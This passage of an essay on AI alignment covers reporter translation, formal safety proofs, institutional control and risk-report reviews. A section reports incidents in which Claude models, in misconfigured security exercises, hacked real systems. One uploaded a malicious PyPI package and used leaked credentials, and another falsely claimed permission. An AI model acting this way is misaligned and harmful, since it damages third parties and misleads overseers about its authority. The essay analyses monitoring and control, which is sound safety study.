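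That seems too good to be true, because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people want from it. If a machine replaced a diamond in the vault with its mirror image, down to the molecules, the result would still be a diamond, and its owner would have no reason to mind. A dog replaced in the same way would look healthy but would starve, because its body could not use ordinary food. A reporter would need information about human purposes to determine that mirroring matters for "healthy dog" but not for "diamond in the vault". The original examples contained only factual answers about easy cases, so it is hard to see where the reporter would get that information. According to this argument, the two guarantees therefore cannot both hold.

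This argument is not a proof, and it has several weak points. Labels that a method derives from its original data contain no new information, so repeating the process can't add any. If the data and the method's assumptions were enough to settle every case, one could in principle settle them all at once. Otherwise, useful predictors would run out, and the argument depends mostly on the assumption that they never do.

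The process could also improve forever without getting far. Suppose a program judges whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, and each new version learns to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. Every version handles cases the previous one couldn't, but none learns anything about astrology.

In practice, small errors would also accumulate. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of completing 100 rounds without an error would be about 37%.

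A useful reporter also doesn't need to answer every question. It could answer "unclear" for a diamond that has been taken apart and reassembled atom by atom. A system that acts only on a clear "yes" could then choose plans that leave the diamond alone. Defenders of the argument reply that a reporter must understand people's values even to know when a case is unclear. That may be true for a reporter that has to be as useful as possible, but a very cautious one can answer "unclear" in any unfamiliar case, including many harmless ones. The argument therefore makes a good case against expecting a perfect translator from easy examples alone, but it doesn't show that people need one.

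### What does a proof about a model cover?

Some researchers want to replace trust in a network's categories with mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the actions meet the specification, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, and anyone can check the result. No one needs to understand the network that proposes the actions, because the proof concerns what those actions do in the world model.

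This would remove the need to translate the network's categories, but people would still have to build their own categories into the model and the specification. Suppose a verifier uses a model of cups, tables and tilting to prove that a kitchen robot will never spill coffee. If the model omits the cat, the proof is valid but doesn't cover a collision with the cat. Likewise, the program derived that a cold glass survives boiling water because its author had left out one way for things to break.

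One can write the resulting limit as

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

If a proof limits the first probability to one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model omits something relevant, the total is still about one in a thousand. Improving the proof would barely change the total.

If Smith is right that no finite world model captures everything relevant, no guarantee can cover every situation. Andrew Dickson made a more practical objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, and that the systems behind the worst threats are too complex to model in enough detail. Supporters can reply that a safety model doesn't have to predict everything. It can allow for a wide range of possible events, and the robot can stop whenever its sensors detect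 something outside that range. This works well for a robot that is safe when it stands still but less well for an aircraft, and it requires sensors that can detect the unexpected event.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) suggests a less demanding design for decisions such as who qualifies for a state benefit. Experts specify a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, with entries for employment, income, residence and past contributions. A language model reads the application and proposes a value for each variable, but the network does the reasoning. A rejected applicant can then point to the exact entry or link they think is wrong.

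This design confines the mismatch to one place but doesn't remove it. Leonelli says that turning ordinary language into the network's variables is an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads an application, it might leave out the variable that would have exposed the mistake, so the design always includes the central ones. If the experts forgot a variable, such as unpaid care for a relative, the network will reason correctly about an incomplete description of the applicant. Someone with the authority to revise the network then has to do so.

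### Control without full translation

People already control specialists whose categories they don't share. A hospital manager may not know how an anaesthetist judges that a patient is about to wake, but can require a licence, keep records of the drugs used, compare results with other hospitals and suspend an anaesthetist whose patients come to harm. Institutions also use categories that fit people badly. A tax office's definition of a dependant may leave out someone a family supports, but the family can appeal.

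The same methods work on machines. Developers can test a system on many tasks, limit what it can reach, require a person's approval for certain actions and retrain it after a mistake. They can do all of this without fully translating the system's categories. Someone who presses the emergency stop on a robot arm only needs to see that the arm is about to hit a person.

These methods still need some shared understanding, because people have to recognise a bad result. The hidden theft is difficult because they can't. People also need time to correct a mistake before it does permanent harm. The hospital comparison also makes machines look easier to control than they may be. The anaesthetist shares most of the manager's everyday categories, wants the patient to live, fears losing their licence and treats one patient at a time. An AI system may have none of these characteristics, and thousands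 of copies can make the same mistake at once.

A mismatch of categories makes control harder but does not generally make it impossible. Whether it is the main obstacle for current systems depends on what has gone wrong with them.

### Models that broke into real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured and the models could reach the real internet.

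In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a real security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that this was all part of a simulation.

Mythos 5 seems to have had a proper category for real systems, though a defender of the thesis might suspect otherwise. To test this, Anthropic showed other copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the rest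 it didn't address whether the evidence was real.

This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model mentioned the matter only when it came up. The original model had also been told it had no internet access, which was a good reason to doubt some of the evidence. But the result shows that Mythos 5 could distinguish real systems from simulated ones.

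Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Just before the model committed to uploading the package, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real from 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

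Instructions in ordinary language also worked, but their effect weakened within a few turns. When a reminder to leave alone any system the task didn't name came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the model had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. The wording was the same in both cases, so a failure to translate the instruction into the model's categories would not explain the drop.

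The simulation account doesn't fit every incident. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote that it had found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission to enter the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it had none. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share in which the model acted against the system from 69% to 23%. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 evidently had a usable category of permission but did not apply it until somebody raised the question.

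Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task. These faults, which people also have, differ from lacking a category. Mythos 5 and its developers shared the distinction between real and simulated, but the incidents still happened. The incidents therefore suggest that ontology mismatch is not the only way to lose control of a system.

The incidents also show that simple controls can work without any translation. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. In another incident, an unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target and attacked the target's neighbours. When Anthropic replayed the incident and let the model abandon the task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of losing the target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried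 to give up after accidentally making its task impossible, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried seven more times before the session ended.

The developers' world model was also wrong, because it described the exercises as sealed. A proof based on that description would have guaranteed that no outside system was in danger.

Translation would still have been useful. Anthropic used a tool that turns a network's internal activity into paragraphs of English, like the reporter in the vault. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the tool's description suggested that they were real. But the tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up details, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model's statements didn't match its internal state. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the incident, because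 the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. The classifiers that ship with a related model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

Correction after the errors has only partly helped. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Those two models always wrote beforehand, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

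### What do current assurances rest on?

No developer currently offers a proof that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) instead argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low, partly because the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, severe misalignment across many situations would probably have been noticed, and safeguards would probably prevent some kinds of catastrophe. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

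METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or because training had made the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

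Their review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

If they are right, current safety depends little on people's ability to read or correct the models' categories. An assurance based on the models' limited abilities also weakens as those abilities grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private information, again judged that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.
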